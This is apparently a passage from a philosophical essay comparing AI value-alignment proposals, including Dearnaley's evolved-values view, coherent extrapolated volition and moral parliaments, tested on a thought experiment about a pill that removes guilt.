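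The same reader said that evolutionary psychology would push an AI towards tribalism, since concern for everyone is a late development. Dearnaley replied that loyalty to a small tribe has become maladaptive in a world of nuclear-armed alliances, so people should now treat roughly the whole species as their tribe. The reader pointed out that technologically advanced tribes are destroying each other right now. Dearnaley's reply gives a good practical reason for wider loyalty, but it depends on the danger of war, so it would not extend to a small group too weak to threaten anyone.

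Another comment described the proposal as a continuation of coherent extrapolated volition, not an alternative to it, and Dearnaley largely conceded this. When evolved values are seriously maladaptive and there is no easy fix, he would have the AI discuss with people what they would want under Yudkowsky's improved conditions, to which he adds being "more evolved". He would perhaps take this process only part of the way. He regards this kind of reflection as itself an evolved ability. This position is reasonable, but it means that most criticism of an evolved emotion would have to come from the extrapolation he set out to replace.

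If Kurth is right that guilt is a cultural invention, it might not count as a human value under Dearnaley's definition, except as a means to fairness or something else that evolved. Guilt would have a better claim if Trivers is right that it evolved, but the definition covers preferences about outcomes, and guilt may only be part of what produces those preferences. Ruth and Tom could value guilt in the same way whichever account is true, so evidence about its origin would not tell us whether Ruth values it for its own sake.

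### A pill that replaces guilt

Suppose that researchers develop a pill that removes guilt but leaves people just as honest, considerate and quick to make amends. After long reflection, 80% of people would take it. Tom is among the other 20%, who would see losing guilt as the loss of something valuable.

Under Yudkowsky's original rules, the 80% could not simply outvote Tom's group, because strong, settled wishes count for more than weak or confused ones. He allows that a strong preference among 10% of humanity might cancel a muddled one among 60%. An AI following those rules would probably refuse to give everyone the pill, but might let people choose to take it.

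If it also followed the advice in *Changing Emotions*, it would offer small doses and make sure each person could change back. This would protect Ruth from a sudden mistake, but would not help her decide whether to start.

In Newberry and Ord's parliament, the delegates might agree on a weaker pill that ended guilt after a person had made amends. Dale and Saad's parliament would probably not agree, so it would do nothing. The designers would have to decide whether doing nothing meant withholding the pill or letting people take it.

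Dearnaley's AI would have little guidance. People would disagree about the pill, so guilt would not be among the values that the great majority share. Different societies could make different rules about it, provided they respected those shared values.

Letting each person choose would still leave Tom with a problem, because he wants friends who would feel guilty if they wronged him. If Ruth takes the pill, he can't get that by refusing it himself. With bargaining, he could at least ask her to take it on weekdays, when guilt over small mistakes at work keeps her awake, and skip it when she is with her friends.
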